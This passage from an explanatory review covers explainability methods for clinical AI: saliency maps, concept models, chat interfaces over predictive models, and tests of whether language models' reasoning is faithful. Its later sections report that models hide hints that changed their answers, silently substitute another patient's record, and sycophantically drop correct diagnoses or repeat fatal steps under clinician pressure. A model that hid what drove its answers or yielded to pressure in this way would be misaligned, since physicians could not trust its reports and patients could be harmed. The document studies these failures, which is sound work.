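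The map also shows only where the evidence was. A bright patch over the man's heart could mean that the network responded to the heart's width, to calcium in a valve or to the wire of a pacemaker. All three are in the same place, but only the width would justify the report.

#### Does the map depend on the model?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that an explanation should pass. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This erases what the network learned, so its saliency maps should change. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network to memorise them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

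Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the score. Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the gradients to give sharper pictures, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. An outline of the heart looks reasonable on a chest X-ray, so a physician would have no reason to suspect the map.

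*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test results depend on the images used. In its tests, each picture had two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, so failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless everywhere. Passing the original test is also weak evidence that a method works, since it only rules out a map that ignores the model.

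#### Does the map find the disease?

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines of findings on chest X-rays and found that the maps located findings less accurately than radiologists did. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria used the same benchmark. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, the brightest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM saliency map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the transformer's maps and 88.8% for radiologists who marked one point per finding.

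Accuracy varied widely around the average. On the NIH images, the convolutional network's maps correctly located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, they located thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time. An enlarged heart is large and in a predictable place, so the physician can't assume that maps for smaller findings will be as good.

Training a network to produce maps that fall on the disease more often may not make the maps more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumour classifier to give matching maps before and after a scan was flipped or cropped. The map's brightest point then fell inside the tumour 36.0% of the time, up from 27.2%. To test faithfulness, they covered the scan starting with the areas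 the map marked brightest, and measured how quickly the predicted probability fell. The new maps did slightly worse on this test. They did slightly better when the researchers started from a blank image and restored the same areas first, and a third test found no difference.

Earlier work had shown that a model can predict the type of tumour in this dataset from information outside the tumour. A map that highlights areas outside the tumour may therefore accurately show that the model relies on the wrong information. If training moves the highlighting onto the tumour without changing what the model uses, the radiologist can no longer see this problem from the map.

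#### Does a sensible map mean a correct finding?

A physician looking at the map mostly wants to know whether to believe the finding. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the map could indicate this at all three sites. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the shoulders or background, then checked how well this measure separated correct reports of a finding from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the convolutional network, the measure scored 0.48 on the NIH images, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the cut-off for reporting a finding, scored between 0.61 and 0.69.

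Combining the maps with confidence didn't help detect errors. After accounting for confidence, concentrated maps were slightly more common with false alarms at the NIH, but more common with correct findings in Hanoi. An error detector that used the maps and was calibrated at the NIH therefore performed worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone.

The Grad-CAM maps in this study passed Adebayo's test with random weights, so they did depend on the model. They failed to expose errors because they contain no independent check on the model's score. In many convolutional networks, including this one, the score for a finding is a constant plus the average of the map's values before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed over the image. When the network is confidently wrong, some image features strongly support the wrong conclusion, and these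 are usually somewhere in the chest.

Concentration of a heatmap's colour on the chest is a crude measure, because a radiologist would look for the colour to fall on a particular shadow. Chapagai and colleagues also did not test how radiologists use the maps. But their results make it hard to defend heatmaps as a general safeguard against false alarms.

A single confidence score doesn't show how stable it is. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes two common remedies. Developers can train several models separately and compare their predictions, or run one model repeatedly with different random parts switched off. If five models return between 74% and 85% for the man on the treadmill, the physician knows that the 80% didn't depend on a single training run. But if developers trained all five on the same hospital's records, the models may all have learned to rely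 on the referring clinic.

Explanation methods can also disagree. The review warns physicians against choosing whichever map matches their impression, since it would only confirm what they already thought. It recommends consulting validation data and raising the discrepancy with the supplier, but those data may not exist. The review cites a survey of radiology studies published between 2016 and 2021, in which only one of the 179 studies that included an explanation method formally measured the quality of its explanations.

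### Similar cases

To show what happened with similar patients, the software needs a definition of similarity. It describes each patient with a list of numbers and retrieves the past patients whose numbers are closest to the current patient's. The numbers can be clinical values, such as age and ST depression, or can come from one of the last layers of the neural network. In the second case, the nearest patients are those the model processes most like the current one.

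Distance in clinical values is easier to check, and developers can include digoxin in it even if the model ignores the drug. Distance inside the network reveals more about the model. If the man's nearest neighbours by this measure have little in common except their referring clinic, the physician learns that the 80% may depend on the clinic.

If 40 of 50 similar patients had narrowed arteries, the true proportion could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. The group may also be unrepresentative. Hospitals can confirm narrowed arteries only in people who had further imaging, and physicians order that imaging mostly for patients they are worried about. If the database includes only confirmed diagnoses, narrowed arteries will be more common in it than among the people who come to the clinic.

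Retrieved cases usually play no direct part in the prediction. The model calculates its 80% first, and the software then searches for similar cases. Prototype models are an exception. During training they learn a set of typical examples for each diagnosis, and they calculate each prediction from the new case's similarity to those examples. The comparison on the screen is then part of the calculation, although the network may still score two images as similar for reasons a radiologist wouldn't recognise.

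### Models that predict through clinical concepts

Some developers build the model in two stages so that they don't have to reconstruct an explanation afterwards. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested this design on knee X-rays. One network estimates ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a smaller network then predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. A radiologist can read the estimates, and if an apparent bone spur is really an artefact, she can correct the value and get a new prediction.

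This two-stage model was about as accurate as an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist correcting the model by replacing its estimates with values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two features reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar simulation for cancer imaging. Corrections improved the separation of malignant from benign cases by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as above. Both simulations assume a radiologist who knows which estimates are wrong and never makes a mistake, so corrections by real radiologists would probably help less.

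A correction can also make the prediction worse. This happened with a model that Koh and colleagues had trained with much more weight on the final answer than on the features. Its value for "bone spur" no longer corresponded closely to bone spurs, so inserting the true value made the second stage's prediction less accurate.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied models with an extra channel for information the named concepts leave out. The second stage learns to combine this channel with the estimated concepts, including their usual errors. A user who corrects one concept and leaves the rest can create a combination that did not occur in training.

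They tested this on bird photographs, with 50 concepts per model. Even when the models were trained to predict well once a user had corrected every concept, 91.2% of the sampled correction sequences made predictions worse at some point, on average, than no corrections at all. Penalizing these setbacks during training reduced the share to 51.4%. Most of the setbacks were small, and the bird results don't establish how often radiologists would encounter them. But a radiologist is likely to stop after correcting one or two concepts, which is when these setbacks occur.

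Reducing harm is not enough either, since a model that ignores every correction does no harm. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore measured the benefit separately:

$$\text{error after correction} = \text{error before} + \text{harm} - \text{gain}$$

They applied this to breast ultrasound, where radiologists describe a lump by features such as its margin and orientation. One training method focused on the worst result a correction could produce. In all 21 comparisons with training for the average result, where both models started from the same predictions, this method reduced harm but reduced the gain by even more. A supplier who advertises "safe corrections" should therefore report how much the corrections help.

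Some concepts depend on others, and a good interface should update them together. *TRACE* (2026), a model for following brain tumours over time, calculates quantities such as the percentage change in volume directly from the measured volumes. If a clinician corrects one volume, the software recalculates every quantity that depends on it.

The physician treating the 58-year-old would face a simpler limit. Suppose her assistant uses the concepts "ST depression" and "typical chest pain" but has no concept for a drug's effect. It estimates the ST depression accurately, so she has nothing to correct. She could enter a level ST segment to get a lower number, but she would be giving the model false data to make up for a missing concept.

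Developers can look for concepts in an ordinary network too. One method, TCAV, collects images with and without a feature, such as lung nodules with spiky edges, and finds the pattern of internal values that separates them. It then calculates the fraction of cases in which the feature raises the score for cancer. The result describes the model in general, and the radiologist still can't correct the feature for her patient. Koh and colleagues also read concepts less accurately from an ordinary network than from one they had built around those concepts.

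### Matching the method to the question

| The physician's question | Method | What the answer means | What it does not mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why coronary disease? | Shapley values | How far each finding moved the prediction from the average of a comparison group | That the finding caused the disease, or that the risk would drop by this amount without it |
| Why not chest wall pain? | Shapley values for both diagnoses | Which findings favour one diagnosis over the other in the model | Anything about a diagnosis the model does not calculate |
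| What would have changed the recommendation? | Counterfactual or what-if query | The model's output for different data | That treatment would have this effect, or that such a patient could exist |
| Why did the assistant report this finding on the image? | Grad-CAM | Where the evidence for the finding lay | What the model detected there, or that the finding is real |
| How certain is it? | Several models, or repeated runs of one | How much the estimate varies | That the models do not share an error |
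| What happened with similar patients? | Case retrieval | How patients who were close on the chosen measure turned out | That they match him on anything the measure ignores, such as digoxin |
| Which findings did the model recognise, and what if one is wrong? | Concept model | The estimates behind the prediction, and the new prediction after a correction | That every correction helps, or that the concepts cover everything relevant |

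## How does a question typed in clinical language reach the model?

A physician's question has to be translated into specific operations before any of these methods can answer it. For example, finding out how a level ST segment would have affected the 80% probability requires choosing the what-if query, selecting the right patient, finding the input for ST depression and setting it to zero. On a dashboard, the physician does all this herself using tabs, menus and sliders. In a conversational interface, she types "What would his probability be if the ST segment had stayed level?" and a language model turns the question into a command. The software runs the command on the predictive model and displays the result.

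The answer depends on how accurately the physician's question is translated into the model's inputs. The Cleveland Heart Disease dataset, a public collection of 303 patient records, has one input for the depth of ST depression during exercise and another for the slope of the ST segment, which can be "flat". If a physician asks about a "level" ST segment, meaning one without depression, a language model could take her to mean a flat slope. Cardiologists find a flat slope suspicious, so she might get a higher probability than before, calculated correctly from an input she didn't intend to change.

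### Three ways to translate a question

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduces a small formal language with operations such as "filter", "change" and "likelihood". The researchers trained T5, a language model that is small by current standards, to translate English into it. For the man on the treadmill, the command would roughly be to filter the data to his record, change the ST depression to 0 and show the likelihood of disease.

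A program generated 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs of questions and commands by filling in question templates with the names of the dataset's inputs. While T5 writes a command, the software blocks anything the formal language doesn't allow, so the command always follows the grammar, though it can still be the wrong one. On 190 questions about diabetes that online workers had reworded, the best version of T5 produced exactly the right command 76.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 84.4% when the training examples had included the same combination of operations and 51.2% when they hadn't.

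A later approach, prompt chaining, needs no special training. It leads a general-purpose language model through a series of prompts, perhaps to identify first what kind of explanation the user wants and then which patient she means. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites the LLMCheckup system as an example. In any such chain, a mistake in an early step can carry over to the later ones.

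Function calling can do the translation in one step. The software sends the language model the physician's question and a list of functions, each with a description and the arguments it needs. The language model returns the name of a function and fills in the arguments. Developers can add a method by writing a description, whereas TalkToModel would need a new operation and new training examples. But a language model that writes its function calls as ordinary text can name a function that isn't on the list, an error that TalkToModel's grammar prevents.

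### A language model that never receives the results

Barbu and colleagues used function calling for their Explainability Assistant, which only explains predictions made by a separate model, a decision tree. The tree reaches each prediction through at most four questions about the patient. The researchers trained it on the Cleveland data. It was right for 80% of 60 test patients and missed a quarter of those with heart disease. Its thirteen inputs include age, type of chest pain and ST depression, but no drugs.

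The language model can choose from twenty functions. Some run the methods from the previous section, such as Shapley values, counterfactuals and what-if queries. Others display a patient's record, count the patients in a subgroup or list the cases the tree got wrong. For each question, the language model returns its function calls and a short statement of what it will do. For the treadmill question, the statement might be "I will recalculate the prediction with an ST depression of 0", and the call would contain the man's patient number and the new value. The assistant's own server then runs the function and puts the result into a fixed template. The language model never receives the result, even when the physician asks her next question.

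This keeps patient records and results away from the outside company that runs the language model. Barbu and colleagues call the design "Zero-Leakage", which slightly overstates the protection, because the physician's typed question still goes to that company. If she mentions the man's age, his digoxin and the date of his test, those go too. The design also prevents the language model from misquoting a figure, because it never receives the figure. And because the screen shows the function call, the physician can notice if the language model changed the slope instead of the depth.

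The language model receives a history of the physician's questions and the function calls, but not the answers. It therefore can't use an odd result to detect that it chose the wrong function, and it can't summarise or compare results. If the physician asks why the second factor on the list ranks so high, the model can't identify that factor. One user noticed that the assistant tended to return a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor.

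### Correct answers to the wrong question

Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 conversational turns. Joint accuracy, the share of turns for which a model produced both the right functions and the right arguments, ranged from 0.72 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.90 for a version of Google's Gemma 4. On the 98 direct questions, scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Of the 15 turns with a request that conflicted with the earlier conversation, the best Gemma model handled 13 correctly and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite handled two.

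In 97 of the turns, the language model should not have called any function, for example because the question didn't identify a patient. Gemini called one anyway in about a third of them. Barbu and colleagues still chose Gemini for their user study because its service was more stable and easier to integrate.

The most worrying failure is that GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user when a question didn't identify a patient. A physician who asks only "What was the main reason?" could then get an accurate explanation of another patient's prediction. If that patient also had ST depression, the answer would look right, and only the patient number would reveal the mistake. Developers could prevent this by taking the number from the record open on the physician's screen instead of from the language model.

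Some models also treated questions about treatment, prognosis or referral as requests for data, and responded with several explanations of the prediction. Suppose the physician asks whether digoxin could account for the result. The tree has no input for drugs, so the correct response is that it can't be used to answer her question. A list of Shapley values without digoxin would suggest that the drug made no difference. Kimi K2.5 responded to one unsupported request by inventing a function. That does less harm, because the software can't run the function and the physician gets no number to misread.

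Barbu and colleagues wrote the first test questions by hand, used Claude Opus 4.7 to produce more like them, and then reviewed and corrected the additions. Busy physicians will probably type questions with more abbreviations and half-finished thoughts, so accuracy in a clinic could well be lower.

### Chat, dashboard or both

Slack and colleagues asked 45 health workers ten factual questions about a diabetes model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Each person used TalkToModel for five questions and a dashboard for the other five. With TalkToModel, they gave up less often, took about half as long, and correctly answered 91.8% of the questions they completed, compared with 66.1% on the dashboard. Nearly half of their mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important factors for one patient, which required them to open the right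 tab, select the patient and rank the factors.

Barbu and colleagues saw similar trouble in a much smaller study. They connected the Explainability Assistant and a dashboard to the same decision tree and the same explanation methods, so that the two differed only in how users asked questions. Ten people took part, but the researchers discarded five submissions that showed signs of AI-generated answers or other cheating to get the payment. The remaining five participants had backgrounds in medicine, radiotherapy, physiotherapy or public health. Each answered six questions on each interface.

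All five could report a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one finding with either interface. When asked which finding contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly in the chat. On the dashboard, all five instead named the finding that mattered most across all patients, which was displayed next to the individual patient's ranking. A physician who makes this mistake would misunderstand why the model made its prediction for her patient.

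The chat also confused one participant about which model made the predictions. The participant was asked to describe the predictive model and named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation. Someone who makes this mistake might trust a prediction because Gemini is good at medicine, although the prediction comes from a small tree trained on 237 patients.

Participants rated the chat higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, with a median difference of two points on a five-point scale. The median difference was zero for trust and for how likely they were to use it. The researchers interviewed three participants, who all wanted one tool that combined both interfaces. One suggested a chat panel inside the dashboard, and another suggested charts inside the chat.

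A sample of five people can reveal a misunderstanding but not how common it is. Four correct answers out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 99%. One person in five confusing the two models is compatible with a true confusion rate from under 1% to about 72%. It's reasonable to test the combined tool people wished for, but three interviews don't establish that it would work better.

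Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) had already built a combination of this kind in *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*. Their software compares each question with the ones it supports. Close matches go to TalkToModel's T5 parser, and everything else goes to Claude Haiku, a general-purpose language model. Claude also receives the patient's values and the results on the screen, so it can discuss them, which the Explainability Assistant's language model can't do. But it can also misstate them, and the patient's data leave the system.

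Users can click on a risk factor to read published evidence about it. Another language model gathered the references beforehand and people checked them, so the software doesn't have to produce citations on the spot. A chart compares the range of values in the medical literature with an "AI-observed range". For glucose, the AI-observed range covers the middle half of the values among patients who received the same prediction.

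Of the 30 health professionals who tried the system, 17 said that overlap between the two ranges increased their trust. That trust is partly misplaced, because some of the overlap results from how Samimi and colleagues chose the range. They had also tried a wider one, and chose the middle half partly because it agreed well with the medical literature. The range also describes the patients who received a prediction, not what caused the prediction, so it can be entirely plausible without being a faithful explanation.

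The participants included 23 nurses but only two physicians. They used the chat about 17 times each and the charts about five times. This difference may not reflect a preference for the chat, because they had instructions to use it and the researchers excluded people who asked far fewer questions. No comparison group had the dashboard alone, so the study didn't measure what the chat added.

### How people read and use the answers

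A physician can catch a mistranslated question only if she looks at how the software interpreted it. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 US clinicians work through two complex hospital cases with a language model. In 86% of the encounters, the clinicians used the model to look something up, such as a dose. In 70%, they scanned the reply for a particular word or number and ignored much of the rest. They wanted medical information, not explanations of a predictive model, but they would probably read such explanations the same way.

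For one case, five of the 12 participants had to write a note to a specialist and then use it as their prompt, while the other seven typed whatever they liked. The five checked more carefully whether the reply addressed the main problem, but the note may not explain the whole difference because the two groups were different people.

The same five also looked at 14 designs for displaying a recommendation. They liked tables, cards and scores that showed everything at once, and disliked having to zoom in or open panels. Some rejected percentages, and one said that a confidence of 63% didn't correspond to any decision they made. By contrast, many of Panigutti and colleagues' participants wanted to know how reliable a suggestion was. None of the 12 used a voice interface in the study, and in interviews they discussed it mainly for taking notes. Rahdari and colleagues concluded that spoken answers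 suit diagnostic work poorly because a clinician can't skim them.

The answer itself should show how the system interpreted the question. "Patient 112, ST depression changed from 2 mm to 0: 35%" takes a second to read, and a physician looking for the 35% will probably see the rest. She is much less likely to open a separate list of function calls.

Even a correctly translated question may not lead to a better decision. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a controlled, non-clinical experiment in which 306 people recruited online judged loan applications. Participants decided on ten applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group, the prediction-only condition, saw the advice without an explanation. The others could explore five explanation methods through a dashboard or one of three chats. Two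 of the chats used buttons, and one of these also referred to the participant's own reasons. The third used GPT-4 and accepted typed questions.

| Interface | Kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong | Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Chat with buttons | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
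| Chat with buttons and the user's own reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Chat with a language model | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

All four explanation interfaces made people more likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice, and the chat with a language model was significantly worse than the dashboard. Only the plain chat with buttons made people significantly more likely to accept correct advice, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who used the language model were also the worst at naming the inputs that mattered most to the predictive model, although they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group. He et al. suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. They added the language-model group after registering their plan for the experiment, so the results for that group need confirmation.

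These results are compatible with the success of TalkToModel, because the two studies set different tasks. Slack and colleagues asked people to find facts about a model, and a chat is a quick way to find them. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to judge whether the model was right, so they also needed a reason to doubt it. The physician can learn from a chat within seconds that a level ST segment would have lowered the model's estimate from 80% to 35%, but she still has to think of the digoxin herself. She may resist wrong advice more often than those participants did, because she knows far more about chest pain than most of them probably knew about lending.

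## Can a language model report why it suggested a diagnosis?

The language model in the Explainability Assistant only passed questions to a separate decision tree. A physician can instead describe the 58-year-old to a language model and ask it what is wrong with him. The same model then suggests coronary disease and writes the explanation, and the physician has no second model to query about how it works.

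### Reasoning, rationales and references

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer, and some interfaces show them. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, so if the steps mention ST depression, those words can affect the diagnosis. But the model also has the original case, and might have given the same diagnosis without the steps. The steps are evidence of what could have influenced the answer, but it takes a test to find out whether they did.

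If a physician asks "Why coronary disease?" after the model has suggested that diagnosis, the model generates a rationale from the case, its earlier answer and her question. This rationale could not have influenced the diagnosis because it was generated afterward. It is useful for showing her how someone could argue for the diagnosis, but a fluent model can also argue for a wrong one.

The interface may also cite medical literature, which is evidence about the medicine but not about how the model used this man's findings.

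### Testing with a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced a simple test of faithfulness in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert, or sample questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them.

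A hospital could run this test on the man's case. It would first submit the case ten times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the model puts coronary disease first every time and cites the ST depression. The hospital then adds one sentence, "A colleague thinks this is chest wall pain", and submits the case ten more times. Chest wall pain comes first in seven of these runs. Only two of those seven explanations (29%) mention the colleague, and the other five attribute the ST depression to digoxin.

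The five explanations about digoxin are medically sound, and a physician would find them plausible. But digoxin was also on the man's medication list in the first ten runs, and the model put coronary disease first each time, so the drug alone can't explain why the answer changed. The explanations leave out the colleague's opinion, which can explain the change.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint always suggests an answer the model did not give on its own, and only the cases in which the model switches to that answer count. This makes the test fairer, because a model that ignored the hint has no reason to mention it.

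Chen and colleagues applied the test in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young then used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, with 498 questions on general and scientific subjects. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It averaged 53.9% for hints that test whether a model goes along with someone's stated opinion.

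A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may also omit it because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a physician who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. The exact percentages are less certain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

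The results on medical questions are worse. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. The researchers then added a false hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong.

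| Model | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

Claude was more open about the hint but no more resistant to it. The hint was blunt, though, and a model that treats it as an answer key is arguably following instructions. The closest equivalent in a clinic is probably a confident wrong diagnosis copied into the patient's record. A subtler cue had almost no effect on the three models. When the correct answer to every sample question was option B, the models chose a wrong B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

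*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because every explanation leaves something out and what remains may still be accurate. If the colleague's remark led the model to give the digoxin more weight, the five explanations are incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a fabrication, but it doesn't help the physician much. The missing part is what she most needs, because she wouldn't count the answer as a second opinion if she knew it rested on a colleague's guess.

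### Changing the clinical details

The researcher can also change a clinical fact and see whether the text and the answer change too. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 language models on four sets of medical questions. They changed a patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or swapped "mild" and "severe". In one example, when they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug as its answer.

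Across the 11 open models whose reasoning could be examined, 72.9% of such changes altered neither the reasoning text nor the answer. Two physicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers are less worrying than they sound. The bigger problem is that the reasoning text mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. When the text omits a detail, a physician reading it can't tell whether the model considered the detail and rightly ignored it or missed it.

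Xu and colleagues also deleted, cut short or altered steps in the reasoning and let the models continue from there. The typical change in accuracy was about zero. The models still had the question, so they may have worked out the answer afresh without needing the original steps. Nine of the models typically did no better when prompted to reason first than when prompted for the answer alone. Most of the open models were small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion adjustable weights, and the researchers had not stored the reasoning of the three commercial ones. The 72.9% is therefore weak evidence about the most capable models now available.

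Another version of the test removes a finding that the explanation cites. When Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the passages their three models had quoted as reasons, one at a time, only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to name the key clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 MedQA questions. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again:

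$$\text{faithfulness score} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose removal changed the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

The average score was 23.3%. It was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), and also lower for models that gave the same answer each time. Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

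A more ordinary explanation is that correct answers often have several findings in their favour, so removing one changes little. If a 58-year-old man has typical chest pain and ST depression, a cardiologist might suspect coronary disease even without the ST depression. She would then score zero for citing it on a test that checks whether removing a finding changes the diagnosis, although it did influence her. When a model is nearly evenly split between two answers, almost any edit can change its answer, which raises its score without making its explanations more faithful.

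In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o mini answered a question about a newborn with a heart defect. Removing the defect from the question changed the model's answer, but rewording the question with all the clinical facts intact also changed it in one of three attempts. A removal test should therefore count a removal only if it changes the answer more often than rewording does. Without that comparison, removal tests are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hint test, in which the cause of the changed answer is known.

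Bolla and colleagues found that, on average, two models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. This should still worry a hospital that plans to check one model against another. Some of the low overlap may come from differences in wording. If it doesn't, two models that both suggest coronary disease may share little except the conclusion, and their explanations can't both fully explain why it is right.

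### Reasoning text in a working clinic

Even faithful reasoning would help only a physician who had time to read it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system based on Gemini 2.5 models, at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients described their complaint to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a physician watched for safety problems. Their clinicians then received the transcript and a summary that included possible diagnoses. AMIE listed the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointments and ranked it first for 56%.

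The clinicians didn't receive AMIE's reasoning. Brodeur and colleagues withheld it mainly because it was long and clinicians had no feasible way to review it before seeing the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians reported having no chance to read even the transcript or summary. Brodeur and colleagues do not give unfaithfulness as a reason for withholding the reasoning.

To examine AMIE's reasoning afterwards, the researchers used another language model to extract its working list of diagnoses at each turn of the conversation, with a probability for each. AMIE's confidence rose as the conversation went on, but higher confidence was not associated with greater accuracy. Its uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether the final list was right or wrong. A physician who saw the probability of coronary disease rise from 50% to 80% during a chat might think the evidence was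 accumulating, when the rise may show only that the chat was getting longer. The sample was small, and AMIE's list missed the diagnosis in only ten cases, so the researchers could have missed a modest link between confidence and accuracy.

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that giving physicians the reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. This is a prediction, since no clinician in the study used it.

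### When the physician asks again

A physician who doubts the model's answer will probably question it. If she asks, "Couldn't this be chest wall pain?", she also tells the model what she suspects, so her question works much like the hint in the faithfulness test.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran several of the models with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 21 versions. Each version analysed each case 20 times without clinician input, 20 times with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and 20 times with a misleading list that omitted the correct diagnosis and recommended poor next steps. They instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to copy the clinician.

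The models still drew on the lists. A model's diagnoses matched at least three of the expert's in 93.5% of runs with the expert's list, compared with 65.8% without it. The expert's list increased how often the models included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of that gain must be copying, because the correct diagnosis was on the list. The misleading list reduced the figure by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o's figure fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

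Some models also repeated poor next steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps in at least one run, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. The models presented the steps as part of their own analysis, so a physician could easily mistake a repetition of her own error for independent confirmation.

In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues had the model choose one diagnosis, and a simulated clinician then argued against it. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

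| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the correct one | Gave up the correct diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

Suppose the model has chosen coronary disease, the physician argues for chest wall pain, and each is equally likely to be right. If GPT-4o then switches to her diagnosis, the chance that she is right rises from 50% to only about 51%, because it would have switched almost as often if she were wrong. If GPT-5 with reasoning switches, the chance rises to about 80%. But GPT-5 seldom switches, and it keeps a wrong diagnosis almost three quarters of the time when the clinician has the correct one. If it keeps its diagnosis, the chance that she is right therefore falls only to about 44%.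 An ordinary physician can't do this calculation, because her screen doesn't show how readily the model switches.

Giving reasons for her view has no predictable effect either. Adding an argument for her view made GPT-5, run without reasoning, more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis (45.7%, compared with 16.5% when she only stated her view). It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to do so (42.9%, compared with 73.9%).

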